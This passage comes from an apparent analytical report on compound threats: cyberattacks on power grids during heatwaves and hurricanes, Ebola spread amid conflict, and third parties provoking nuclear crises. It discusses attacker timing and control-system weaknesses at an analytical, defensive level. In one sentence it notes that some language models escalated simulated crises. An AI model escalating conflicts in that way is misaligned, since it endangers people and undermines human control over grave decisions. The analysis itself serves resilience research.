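| Customers affected | 0 | 19,800 | 79,200 | 59,400 |

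The heatwave made the attack almost six times as harmful over the whole day. The paper's abstract mentions almost 600,000 customers alongside the 13%, but the detailed results reach that number only when the attacker has twice the resources. The customer figures are rough because they are the state's 19.8 million customers multiplied by a rounded percentage of unserved load.

The interaction effect of 9 points matches the 9% rise in demand, possibly because the attack uses up all the spare supply, so every extra unit of demand goes unmet. Suppose a region normally needs 100 units of electricity and can obtain up to 110. A heatwave raises the need to 109, which the region can still meet. An attack that removes 14 units of supply leaves 96, so the region is 4 units short on an ordinary day and 13 units short on a hot one.

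When Avraam and colleagues doubled the attacker's resources, the worst-hit region lost all its power with or without the heatwave. Unserved load there was 100% of normal demand on the ordinary day and 109% on the hot one. The interaction effect was still 9 percentage points, but it consisted entirely of additional demand in a region that already had no power. They also reduced the resources needed to attack transmission lines, relative to power stations, by two-thirds. About a quarter of the state's electricity then went unserved, which they equate to nearly 5 million customers, and again the weather made little difference.

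Timing matters most to an attacker who is strong enough to use up the spare supply but too weak to cause a general blackout. This is consistent with Chio and colleagues' results for small attacks on strained grids.

### What the blackout would cost

Avraam and colleagues estimated the economic damage from the loss of electricity with a *computable general equilibrium model*, which calculates how prices, production and trade adjust when the supply of something changes. Their model covers 71 sectors in every US state. The heatwave and the cyberattack each had a negligible effect alone, but together they cost New York State $2 million, about 0.05% of its daily output. The loss rose to $21 million when the attacker had twice the resources, and to $120 million, or nearly 3%, when transmission lines took fewer resources to attack.

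Activity fell most at state and local government enterprises, which provide services such as public transport. It fell by 7% when the attacker had twice the resources and by 34% when lines took fewer resources to attack. The abstract's 30% figure describes an attack of roughly the second kind, so it is not comparable with the 13% figure.

Avraam and colleagues treat these sums as a lower bound. Economists designed such models to study changes over a year or more, when businesses have time to find other sources of energy. A business that suddenly loses power may have to close. The modelled losses are a little over $1,000 per megawatt-hour of electricity not supplied. Estimates for real blackouts are much higher, at $3,405 for New York City in 1977 and $9,300 for the north-eastern United States in 2003. The model also leaves out illness and death, which could be the most serious result of losing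 air conditioning in a heatwave.

### How far to trust the New York result

The attacker in this model has complete knowledge of the grid, including the location and capacity of every generator. Real network data are confidential, so even the researchers had to work from public estimates. They defend the assumption as a worst case, which is standard in such studies.

Avraam and colleagues note that forecasters can predict a heatwave up to 72 hours ahead, and they also assume that the attacker uses this warning to prepare and launch a perfectly timed attack. In practice, the attacker would probably need to have gained access beforehand, and that access would have to work at full strength in several places at once on the day.

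These assumptions make the estimate too high, but others may make it too low. Like other standard attacker-defender models, this one leaves out operators' mistakes and automatic failures. It also treats the heatwave only as an increase in demand, although real heat can also reduce the capacity of lines and power stations. The size of the interaction effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is more credible, because a grid with less spare supply can lose less before customers are cut off.

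### Hurricanes and the computers that run a grid

A heatwave mostly leaves equipment intact, but storms and floods can destroy it. Avraam, Dvorkin and Ceferino consider these hazards in a later paper, *Risk of New York City's Electric Power Networks Against Compound Extreme Floodings* (2023). *Tolerating Compound Threats in Critical Infrastructure Control Systems* (Bommareddy, Khan and colleagues, 2024) examines what would happen if a hurricane damaged the system a utility uses to control its grid and a cyberattack followed.

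Servers at a power grid's control centre collect readings from power stations and substations and send commands back. Bommareddy and colleagues assume that a hurricane first floods some of the sites that house these servers, and that an attacker then takes over one server, cuts one site off from the network, or does both. A compromised server can be worse than a stopped one because it can send harmful commands.

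They compared five designs. The two simplest use pairs of servers, with one server in each pair as a spare, at one or two control centres. The other three use groups of six servers that make decisions by voting, so the system still behaves correctly if an attacker controls one server. The largest has three of these groups, all active at once, at two control centres and a data centre.

Bommareddy, Gilby and colleagues, in *Data-Centric Analysis of Compound Threats to Critical Infrastructure Control Systems*, had tested the same designs in 2022 against 1,000 simulated versions of a Category 2 hurricane on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. In 9.5% of the simulations, the hurricane flooded the main control centre and its backup together, and every design stopped working. In the other 90.5%, the outcome depended on the attack:

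| Design | No attack | One server taken over | One site cut off | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One centre, two servers | Works | Attacker in control | Stops | Attacker in control |
| Two centres, two servers each | Works | Attacker in control | Short interruption | Attacker in control |
| One centre, six servers | Works | Works | Stops | Stops |
| Two centres, six servers each | Works | Works | Short interruption | Short interruption |
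| Three sites, six servers each | Works | Works | Works | Works |

The short interruptions last some minutes, while staff bring the backup centre into operation.

The backup centre gave no protection against the hurricane itself because it was close to the main centre and at a similar elevation. This is a common-cause failure, like the two hospital generators in one basement. When the researchers moved the second centre to a site that stayed dry whenever the main one flooded, the three-site design kept working in every simulated hurricane, and the two-centre designs recovered after a short interruption.

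A better location still does not protect the system from a hurricane and an attack together. In the 9.5% of simulations in which the main centre floods, the three-site design has two sites left and needs both. Under the study's rules, an attacker who cuts off either one therefore stops the system. Neither the hurricane nor the attack alone would have stopped it, so the whole 9.5% chance of failure is an interaction effect.

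### The value of choosing the target

The 2022 study assumed that the attacker could always hit whichever site or server would do the most damage. In 2024, Bommareddy and colleagues added an attacker whose possible targets are random. Control sites may use different internet providers, and servers may run different versions of their software, so an attacker may be able to reach only some of them. If the storm has already flooded the site this attacker can reach, the attack does no further damage.

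A storm can make it more useful for an attacker to know which sites matter and be able to hit them. In the three-site example, an attacker who can cut off one site at random has a one in three chance of picking the flooded one. The chance that the system stops is then about 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for an attacker who can choose the site. If no site has flooded, the choice makes no difference, because the system is designed to withstand the loss of any one of the three.

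Bommareddy and colleagues suggest that a realistic attacker falls somewhere between the two. This attacker might know which sites had flooded but have no access to the others.

The 2024 study covered two utilities, Hawaiian Electric and Florida Power & Light. For Hawaii, it used five hurricane paths at two strengths, with 1,000 versions of each, and combined every version with 100,000 random attacks. Because detailed flood data were not available for all of Florida, the researchers invented a "superstorm" that severely floods all the utility's sites at once. They acknowledge that this is not fully realistic and treat it as an upper bound on the flooding a Category 3 hurricane could cause. None of the existing designs dealt adequately with the combined threat.

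### Rebuilding the control system from outside

The voting that protects a control system from an intruder can prevent it from recovering after a storm. The three-site design has 18 servers, and at least 10 must be working correctly for it to make a decision. With two sites left, it has 12 servers, so it can lose one to an attacker while another restarts for maintenance and still have 10. With one site left, it has only six. Even if all six work correctly, they cannot decide anything, including whether to continue as a smaller group.

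Bommareddy and colleagues therefore added *out-of-band reconfiguration*, a way of setting up a new, smaller system from outside the one that can no longer vote. They built it into Spire, an experimental control system, and showed that Spire could then recover from situations that would otherwise have caused long outages, although the method doesn't prevent shorter interruptions.

In the presentation *Intrusion-Tolerant Power Grid Infrastructure*, Babay explains that reconfiguration can help if at least one control centre survives. If none does, a utility might be able to bring in a mobile control centre as part of its disaster recovery. Babay adds that building enough permanent sites to withstand the loss of several at once becomes extremely expensive.

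Reconfiguration creates its own security problem, because anyone who can change which servers are in charge can abuse that power. Bommareddy and colleagues note that in systems that reconfigure automatically, an attacker might force constant changes or shift control to servers the attacker already holds. They conclude that there is still no complete solution. Servers that tolerate intruders and sites that do not flood together are both necessary, but even with reconfiguration, some combinations of storm and attack still stop the system.

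These results describe the control system and give little indication of how many customers would lose power. A grid may keep supplying electricity for a while without its control centre, and a hurricane can black out a city by bringing down lines even if the control centre is unharmed. The model omits damage to lines and substations. It also assumes the cyberattack succeeds, so the percentages do not estimate how likely such an event is.

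### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather, attackers struck about 30 renewable energy sites in Poland and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The cold increased the harm an outage could have caused, but CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, reported that the attack did not interrupt the supply of heat or electricity.

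Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which Western governments associate with Russia's FSB security service. The security company ESET attributed it to Sandworm, which those governments associate with Russian military intelligence, and the industrial security company Dragos linked it to a group that overlaps with Sandworm. The attribution affects how to interpret the attack's timing, because Sandworm had already cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016, while Berserk Bear was better known for gaining and keeping access to networks.

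Dragos judged that the attack looked opportunistic and rushed, which counts against a patient attacker who had prepared everything and was waiting for the coldest week. The attackers may have feared that they were about to lose their access, in which case Axelrod and Iliev's model would predict an early attack whatever the weather. But attackers who had been given a date and were not ready for it would probably have rushed too. The evidence fits a deliberate choice of midwinter, a coincidence, or a late decision to take advantage of the cold.

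### Ukraine's winters

Russia's missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's energy system, which began on a large scale in October 2022, show how an attacker can do physical damage and then undo the repairs by striking again. On 9 January 2026, in freezing weather, a strike left nearly 6,000 apartment blocks in Kyiv without heating, about half of those in the city, according to Mayor Vitali Klitschko. On 20 January another strike cut off heating to more than 5,600 blocks. Klitschko said that repair crews had already reconnected nearly 80% of these after the 9 January strike.

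The crews therefore had to restore heat to about 4,500 buildings for the second time in less than two weeks. Whether the two strikes did more harm together than the sum of each alone depends on how one measures the loss. A building that is still cold from the first strike cannot lose its heating again, so a second strike that comes too soon adds little. One that comes just after the repair causes a new loss and wastes the work. It can also slow the next repair if crews are tired and have used up their spare parts.

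Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system in warm months too, so winter strikes alone do not show that it chose the season for its effect. In June 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that strikes had destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. However, damage done in spring can last into December because power stations are slow to rebuild. The attacker in the New York model has to time the strike to the day, but an attacker who can destroy power stations only needs to destroy capacity faster than engineers can replace it before winter.

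## Epidemics during war and political crisis

When fighting keeps health workers away from a town with Ebola, the outbreak grows in their absence, whereas damage to a power station mostly stays the same while missile strikes keep repair crews away.

The *reproduction number*, *R*, is the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient whom health workers isolate early infects 0.4 other people on average, and a patient they find late infects 1.6. If they isolate a share *c* of patients early, then

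*R* = 0.4*c* + 1.6(1 − *c*)

When 60% of cases are isolated early, the reproduction number, *R*, is 0.88. If fighting cuts that share to 45%, *R* rises to 1.06. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection has 28 cases if *R* is 0.88 and 179 if it is 1.06. For Ebola, ten rounds take about five months.

Even a short lapse can delay the response by longer than the lapse itself. If *R* rises to 1.06 for three rounds, or about six weeks, and then returns to 0.88, there are 119 cases in the third round instead of 68. Cases then take about nine more weeks to fall to 68.

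### How conflict raises R

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died from it, so isolating patients reduces its spread. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, a study of the 2014 outbreak in Lofa County, Liberia, estimates that isolating people who sought care cut their reproduction number by 62%.

Responders can only isolate patients they know about. In late November 2019, attacks and unrest disrupted the response to an Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the town of Beni, alerts about possible cases fell from about 400 a day to between 120 and 150, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) update in APO Group's *Ebola virus disease* (2019). Responders who receive fewer alerts also find fewer cases, so such a fall can look like progress.

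Contact tracing suffered too. Health workers normally spend 21 days monitoring everyone exposed to a patient, so that they can isolate anyone who falls ill. In Oicha, they were reaching only 15% of known contacts by 26 November. WHO had meanwhile moved about a third of its Ebola staff out of Beni.

Vaccination depends on tracing, because teams vaccinate a "ring" of people around each case. *The cost of insecurity* (Jombart, Jarvis and colleagues, 2020) reports that around the city of Butembo, during a violent fortnight in spring 2019, teams failed to start 75% of these rings within 72 hours of exposure. A month later, after a change of strategy, they missed the deadline for 12%.

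When people flee, contact lists become useless and the virus can spread to new places. In early November 2026, during another Ebola outbreak in the same region, Allied Democratic Forces fighters killed 66 civilians at Cantine-Aloya, including three health workers. Daily Sabah's *Ebola spreads into rural areas of DRC as violence hampers response* reports that Ebola patients fled health facilities and that responders lost track of more than 1,000 contacts.

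Distrust can raise *R* even without fighting nearby, if people hide symptoms or refuse vaccination. *Rumor as ethical vernacular* traces distrust of the Ebola response in eastern Congo to decades of conflict, government neglect and frustration with long international intervention. Armed escorts may protect health workers but also make them look like part of the conflict.

### Measuring the effect of violence on Ebola

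The outbreak of 2018–2020 infected 3,470 people and killed 2,287. Several research groups have tried to measure how much violence contributed.

Wells, Pandey and colleagues (2019), in *The exacerbation of Ebola outbreaks by conflict*, built a timeline of conflict events and examined local conditions before and after them. They combined this with case counts to model Ebola transmission from April 2018 to June 2019. They found that the speed of isolation and the effectiveness of vaccination varied notably with the unrest before an event and the disruption after it, and concluded that conflict had reversed a decline in the epidemic.

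*Estimating the impact of violent events on transmission in Ebola virus disease* (Wannier, Worden and colleagues, 2019) compared *R* in health zones (local administrative areas) with and without violence in the previous 21 days. It estimated an average *R* of between 1.01 and 1.07 in zones with recent violence and between 0.61 and 0.86 in the others. On these estimates, the outbreak would have died out without the violence.

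Wannier and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.28 to 0.44 using the dates on which cases were reported, but only 0.17 to 0.20 using the dates on which symptoms began. With reporting dates, some estimates for the calmer zones were also slightly above 1.

Jombart and colleagues studied two attacks that destroyed the treatment centres in Katwa and Butembo in February 2019. *R* rose from 1.10 to 1.22 in the following weeks. They simulated the outbreak with *R* held at 1.10 until the strategy changed in May, and estimated that the disruption caused about 370 extra cases (confidence interval 46 to 610) and 250 deaths. The new strategy included faster action around each case and more dialogue with communities, and *R* fell to 0.82 even though the region remained insecure.

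The kind of violence seems to affect Ebola transmission more than the amount does. In *The Impact of Different Types of Violence on Ebola Virus Transmission*, Kelly, Wannier and colleagues (2020) classified 656 violent or disruptive events, 62 of which were directed at the Ebola response. One such event in the previous 21 days was associated with a reproduction number (*R*) about 10% higher, compared with 2% for one event of any other kind. If *R* starts at 0.95, an event directed at the response would raise it to about 1.05, and any other event would raise it to only 0.97.

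This may explain why Kraemer, Pigott and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics of conflict during the Ebola outbreak*, found no significant link between the number of conflict events and *R* from one fortnight to the next. They counted all kinds of conflict, most of which had nothing to do with Ebola. They also studied only periods of sustained transmission with at least 20 cases, which left out places where the virus died out quickly. Over the whole outbreak, health zones with more conflict per person did have more Ebola cases per person, but the correlation was weak (0.33).

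None of these studies can fully separate cause from effect. Distrust may lead people both to attack a clinic and to hide sick relatives, so *R* could rise after an attack without the attack being the main reason. The outbreak may also provoke violence. Kraemer and colleagues found that conflict events in affected health zones were 2.7 times as frequent in the second half of the outbreak as in the first, compared with 2.0 times in unaffected zones of the same provinces and 1.3 times in the rest of the country. Under-reporting is another problem, and Jombart and colleagues think it probably made their estimate too low.

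*Evaluating the risk of conflict on recent Ebola outbreaks* (Charnley, Green and colleagues, 2024) compares each place with itself, which reduces the problem of differences between places. The risk of reported Ebola cases was 1.88 times as high during conflict in Congo and 1.98 times as high in Guinea, where most of the violence came from riots and protests, though the estimate for Guinea was much less certain. But the association already appears in the week of the conflict, and Ebola takes an average of eight to ten days to cause symptoms. Conflict could hardly have caused most of the cases in that same week, so something else probably explains part of the association.

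The attackers' motives also varied. Kelly and colleagues attribute 42 of the 62 events directed at the response to civilians and only nine to military or political groups. Eleven of the events were protests, some by health workers who wanted hazard pay. Presumably few of these people wanted Ebola to spread. Although the outbreak is good evidence that attacks on responders can prolong an epidemic, it is therefore poor evidence that anyone has attacked them for that purpose.

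### The outbreak of 2026

Congo's current Ebola outbreak, declared in May 2026, is far larger than the outbreak of 2018–2020. WHO had counted 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026), up from 10,990 cases on 8 November, according to Libnanews' *Ebola in DRC*. That is an increase of about 460 cases a week, within the range of 400 to 500 that allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) had reported in mid-November. If reported cases follow the true number, a steady weekly count implies an *R* close to 1, so a modest gain or loss of control decides whether the outbreak shrinks or grows.

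That national average combines very different local situations. Responders had brought most of the early centres of the outbreak under control, including the mining town of Mongbwalu, while infections rose in North Kivu. Then fighting north of Bunia, the hub of the response in Ituri province, closed roads in late November. *Fighting in Eastern DR Congo Forces Ebola Workers to Evacuate* (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026) reports that WHO temporarily withdrew its team from Mongbwalu. About a dozen people, including WHO staff and Congolese health officials, had spent three days trapped by crossfire in a hospital at Akwe.

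Tracing was already failing before that. Libnanews reports that more than 80% of new infections were in people not on any contact list.

Violence does not explain the whole difference between the two outbreaks. The 2026 outbreak is caused by Bundibugyo virus, which has no licensed vaccine, whereas responders in 2018–2020 had an effective vaccine against a different Ebola virus. Late pay and shortages of protective equipment have also slowed the response.

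### Cholera in Yemen

Cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, so war can raise its *R* even where health workers are safe. In Yemen, fighting and air strikes damaged water and sewage systems, and fuel shortages stopped pumps. Many public employees, including health and sanitation workers, went unpaid for months. The epidemic began in late 2016 and surged in April 2017. By the end of 2017, Yemen had recorded about a million suspected cases. Mass vaccination planned for that year did not go ahead, and the first campaign began only in May 2018.

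The 2017 surge also coincided with the rainy season, which makes it hard to say how much the war added. Most cases were suspected rather than laboratory-confirmed, so the total probably includes other kinds of diarrhoea. Still, the war had damaged both the systems that prevent cholera and the hospitals that treat it.

### Attacks on health care

Attacks on health care are common in war. WHO has recorded more than 10,400 attacks in 29 countries and territories since 2018, with about 5,700 deaths, according to Global Issues' *An attack on healthcare every six hours* (2026). More than 900 were between January and August 2026.

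The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition, a group of charities and universities, counted 2,546 incidents of violence or obstruction in 33 countries in 2025, with 455 health workers killed, according to *Health Care Under Attack*, a press release from Physicians for Human Rights. The coalition attributed 64% of the violence to states. It also warns that apparent falls in some countries probably reflect lost funding for reporting, so trends are less reliable than the overall scale.

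Some attackers target emergency responders. PHR describes a deliberate follow-up drone strike in Sudan that hit first responders treating the wounded. This is deliberate compounding on a very small scale, since the second strike also harms people injured in the first. Damage to health care can also worsen a disaster that comes years later. Human Rights Watch's *Global Failure to Protect Right to Health in Conflict* (2026) states that years of attacks on health care by Myanmar's military hampered the emergency response to the March 2025 earthquake.

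### Did anyone exploit COVID-19?

An epidemic could also help an aggressor by keeping governments busy. In March 2020 Islamic State used its newsletter to urge supporters to attack while their enemies were preoccupied with COVID-19. The group also saw the pandemic as a danger, and had advised followers to stay away from places where the disease was spreading.

In *COVID-19 and armed conflict* (2021), the political scientist Tobias Ide compared armed conflicts in nine countries during the first months of the pandemic. Fighting increased in five, where armed groups took advantage of weakened states or the lack of international attention. It fell temporarily in the other four, mostly because groups had trouble with supplies and movement or wanted to win public support. In Colombia, for example, the National Liberation Army (ELN) declared a ceasefire for April 2020 but did not extend it. Nine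 countries are too few to show whether the pandemic increased or reduced fighting worldwide.

US officials accused China of using the pandemic as cover to press its claims in the South China Sea. China also imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020, when limits on gatherings were keeping protests small. But China had been pressing its maritime claims for years, and the huge Hong Kong protests of 2019 had given it a motive for the law before the virus appeared. The pandemic may therefore have affected when China acted more than what it wanted to achieve.

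COVID-19 reduced some military capacity. An outbreak on the US aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* infected more than 1,000 sailors and kept the ship in Guam for weeks, and the United States scaled back a large exercise in Europe. A rival could have seen an opening, but its own forces were exposed to the same virus, and an attacker cannot easily confine a pandemic's effects to the other side.

Some natural disasters coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic by chance. When an earthquake hit Zagreb in March 2020, residents under orders to stay at home had to run into the street. Before Cyclone Amphan in May, Bangladesh evacuated more than two million people and opened thousands of extra shelters so that evacuees could keep further apart. Vanuatu had no known cases when Cyclone Harold struck in April, and it kept foreign aid workers out and quarantined incoming supplies. This slowed the relief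 effort, but Vanuatu avoided a community outbreak until 2022.

### Where decisions stalled in exercises

No government has had to manage a large deliberate epidemic during an international crisis, so the nearest evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which current or former officials talk through a fictional one. In Atlantic Storm, held in Washington in January 2005, former leaders and senior officials played heads of government from Europe and North America. They struggled most over vaccine, because some countries had enough for their whole population, others had very little, and no agreement existed on how to share it. The players also disagreed about closing borders, and the organisers concluded that WHO lacked the authority and money to coordinate the response as the players expected.

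A 2021 exercise run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, with the Munich Security Conference exposed a different gap. WHO can investigate natural outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged biological attacks, but neither process suits an outbreak of unknown origin. A government may not want to ask the Secretary-General to investigate, because the request looks like an accusation. The organisers recommended a new body to assess such outbreaks. They also recommended that countries agree in advance on triggers for early action, so that they can respond before they are certain about the outbreak.

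The results depend partly on the script, since organisers decide how tense the fictional crisis is and what the players know. The retired officials who play also don't face voters or give up real vaccine, so leaders in office might be slower to share. But a similar delay occurred during the COVID-19 pandemic. The UN Secretary-General called for a global ceasefire on 23 March 2020, and the Security Council did not endorse one until 1 July, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether the resolution should mention WHO.

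## How a third party could set off or worsen a nuclear crisis

Leaders who receive a warning of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it, not the months that diplomats had to argue over a COVID-19 ceasefire. If a third party has caused or distorted the warning, the leaders could go to war with a country that has done nothing to them.

A *catalytic war* is one that a third party sets off between two others. The third party may want to weaken both rivals, or to draw a powerful ally into a fight it is losing. It can exploit existing hostility between the rivals, or a crisis that it did not cause.

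### From the Cold War to AI

*On Thermonuclear War* (1960), by the RAND Corporation strategist Herman Kahn, included catalytic war among the ways a nuclear war might begin, and *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) was devoted to the idea. Many strategists considered it unworkable because a third party seemed to need its own nuclear weapon. The superpowers also came to have submarines that could retaliate after a first strike, so neither had to respond before it knew who had attacked.

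At least one state has planned to use other countries' fear of nuclear war to gain protection, though it did not want such a war. In the 1980s South Africa's apartheid government secretly built nuclear weapons and planned to reveal them to Western governments if an invasion threatened, hoping that alarm would bring the United States to its aid.

In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) revived the concept, arguing that digital technology makes it easier for a third party, including a non-state group, to start a chain of reaction and retaliation without acquiring a nuclear weapon. He concludes that AI is adding new routes to accidental nuclear confrontation and making existing ones worse, particularly when leaders act irrationally.

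In 2016 the website AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. According to Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, before Israel's defence ministry exposed the story as fiction. The minister believed the false story, but tweeting was a much smaller step than preparing missiles, and Israel and Pakistan were not in a crisis with each other.

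*Delegating strategic decision-making to machines* (Johnson, 2022) examines how non-nuclear states and non-state groups might use AI to put pressure on nuclear powers. Johnson is pessimistic about whether deterrence based on rational choice can cope with misinformation and manipulation, according to *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), the Arms Control Association's review of his book *AI and the Bomb*. This work identifies possible routes to war but does not measure how likely they are. Some language models have escalated simulated crises, but AI could also help analysts expose a forgery sooner, so its overall effect is uncertain.

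### Why the moment matters

The chance that a misleading event leads to escalation is a product:

P(escalation) = P(misleading event) × P(leaders act on it, if it happens)

To "act on it" here means to take a military step that the other side has to answer. With invented values for one month, the result might be:

| | Calm month | Tense month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misleading event | 1% | 4% |
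| Chance that leaders act on it | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance of escalation | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Misleading events are more common in the tense month because armed forces move around more and analysts look harder for threats. Leaders are also more willing to believe the worst. Together these differences make escalation 200 times as likely as in a calm month. If a year has one tense month and eleven calm ones, the tense month accounts for about 95% of the year's risk.

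A third party is more likely to cause escalation if it waits for the tense month, like the attacker who waits for a cold spell. If a single attempt to mislead the rivals has a 20% chance of producing a convincing event, it has a 1% chance of causing escalation in the tense month, compared with about 0.1% in a random month.

### Two alarms in 1983

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were especially bad in 1983. According to The Raven's *In 1983 we came closer to nuclear war than we knew*, the US Navy sent 40 ships, including three aircraft carriers, near the Soviet Union's Kamchatka Peninsula in April, and a plane from one of the carriers flew over a Soviet base. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board.

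On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, suspected an error and did not report an attack. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles than the few on his screen. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

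An alarm like Petrov's is more believable in a crisis, even if the equipment is no more reliable. Suppose a system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. In calm times, when the daily chance of a real attack is one in 10 million, only about one alarm in 10,000 is genuine. In a crisis that raises the daily chance to one in 10,000, about one alarm in 11 is genuine.

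The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits Petrov with averting a panicked retaliation. That is possible, but it assumes his superiors would have believed him if he had reported an attack. They could have checked the alarm against ground radar, which would have shown no missiles.

The second case, in November, was Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. In the script, fighting between proxies in Yemen, Syria and Iran drew in the superpowers, and a Soviet offensive then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway (Miles, 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). The University of Toronto's *The War Scare That Wasn't* summarises the usual account, in which the Kremlin believed the exercise was cover for a surprise attack.

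Historians disagree about whether this happened. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) describes a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation. Soviet forces did go on alert, and The Conversation reports that the American general Leonard Perroots chose not to respond in kind. If he had, Soviet observers would have seen real NATO preparations alongside the simulated ones. In 1990 a US presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger.

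Miles (2020) disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence effort that supposedly set off the panic, was far from operational at the time, and Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly.

The alert is consistent with the calm, because commanders can order precautions without expecting a war. Miles has strong evidence about the intelligence services and the Soviet Union's allies, but it is harder to know what the few top leaders in Moscow feared, because many of their records remain closed. If Miles is right, even a nuclear exercise in a very tense month did not come close to misleading those leaders, and an estimate of 5% is too high for an event of that kind.

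Neither case involved a third party. They are evidence about how leaders and officers react to a misleading event, but not about how easily an outsider could cause one.

### Attacks on shared systems

*Entanglement* means that nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment or are otherwise hard to separate. For instance, one satellite may watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten such shared command, communication and intelligence systems, even in space or far from the fighting. An attacker might want only to win a conventional battle and still start a nuclear war. *Escalation through Entanglement* discusses three ways this could happen:

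- *Misinterpreted warning.* The attacker disables a warning satellite to help its conventional missiles get through, and the victim takes this for the first step of a nuclear strike.
- *Crisis instability.* The victim fears that it is losing the ability to retaliate, and uses its nuclear weapons while it still can.
- *The damage-limitation window.* The victim had planned to protect itself in a nuclear war by destroying or intercepting the enemy's weapons. It needs the threatened systems to do this, so it feels pressure to act before it loses them.

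The last two do not depend on anyone mistaking the attacker's purpose, because an attack on a shared system degrades the victim's nuclear command whatever the attacker intended (Acton 2019, *For Better or for Worse*).

Acton focuses on states at war with each other. If an outsider damaged a shared system during the war, the victim would have to work out who did it as well as why, and its enemy would be the obvious suspect.

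The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* is more sceptical. It notes that the United States and other countries have struck systems able to carry nuclear or conventional weapons without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that entanglement may deter attacks, because leaders may decide that such targets are too risky. But that risk deters only attackers who want to avoid nuclear war, and it gives a third party that wants two rivals to fight a reason to attack.

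The war in Ukraine partly supports the sceptics. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar, and in June 2025 they hit long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it knew who had attacked, and Ukraine had an obvious conventional motive.

### When leaders are busy with another emergency

Leaders can resemble the single server in the queue model, since each decision about one emergency delays decisions about the others. A disaster may also cut their telephone lines or scatter their advisers. According to the 9/11 Commission, President George W. Bush struggled to reach key officials from his motorcade and plane on 11 September 2001, and his line to the White House shelter kept cutting out.

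US forces around the world raised their alert level that day, while Russia was holding a military exercise. President Vladimir Putin told Washington that he was calling off the exercise. If relations had been worse, or if Putin had been unable to get a message through, each side might have wondered what the other's forces were doing.

A second emergency can make leaders more likely to act on a misleading event, because they have less time to check it. But it can also make them less likely to act. If a warning site goes silent during a hurricane, the storm is a more likely cause than enemy action, so leaders may wait for repairs. The same assumption could delay their response to a real attack.

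### Why a third party might fail

Governments compare several sources before they believe a warning. In the crisis example, a single alarm had about a one in 11 chance of being genuine. If a second, independent system also detects missiles, that chance rises to 99%. If the second system is sure to detect a real attack and detects nothing, the first alarm must be false. A third party would therefore have to mislead both systems. This protection is weaker if the systems share a fault or a source of data, like the hospital generators in the same basement.

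Officers and leaders have doubted isolated alarms. In November 1979, training data on a US warning computer looked like a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip falsely indicated another. Both times, officers checked other sensors, which showed no attack. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alert that reached President Boris Yeltsin, who did not order a strike.

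Including Petrov's alarm, four well-known cases ended without escalation. That is reassuring but not very informative, because even if each had carried a 20% chance of escalation, there would have been a 41% chance that none would escalate. Three of the four never reached a head of state, so they are better evidence about the officers who screened the alarms than about the leaders above them.

Rivals may also suspect a third party, especially if a war would plainly benefit someone else. That suspicion gives them a reason to wait, if they have time. But a state that did attack can exploit the suspicion by blaming an outsider, and deterrence is weaker when the victim does not know whom to punish. Most third parties would also suffer from a nuclear war, which gives them a simpler reason not to provoke one.

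### Crisis hotlines

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled he had first suspected the Soviet Union. When the United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, it used the hotline to Moscow, set up after the Cuban missile crisis, to explain why. A third party had caused an incident between two nuclear powers, and the hotline helped keep the American response from looking like an attack.

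A hotline can lower the chance that leaders act on a misleading event, but only if each side answers and believes what it hears. Denials are hard to trust because an attacker would deny responsibility just as an innocent government would. Political disputes can also interrupt contact when tension is high. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that US-China military talks on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024.

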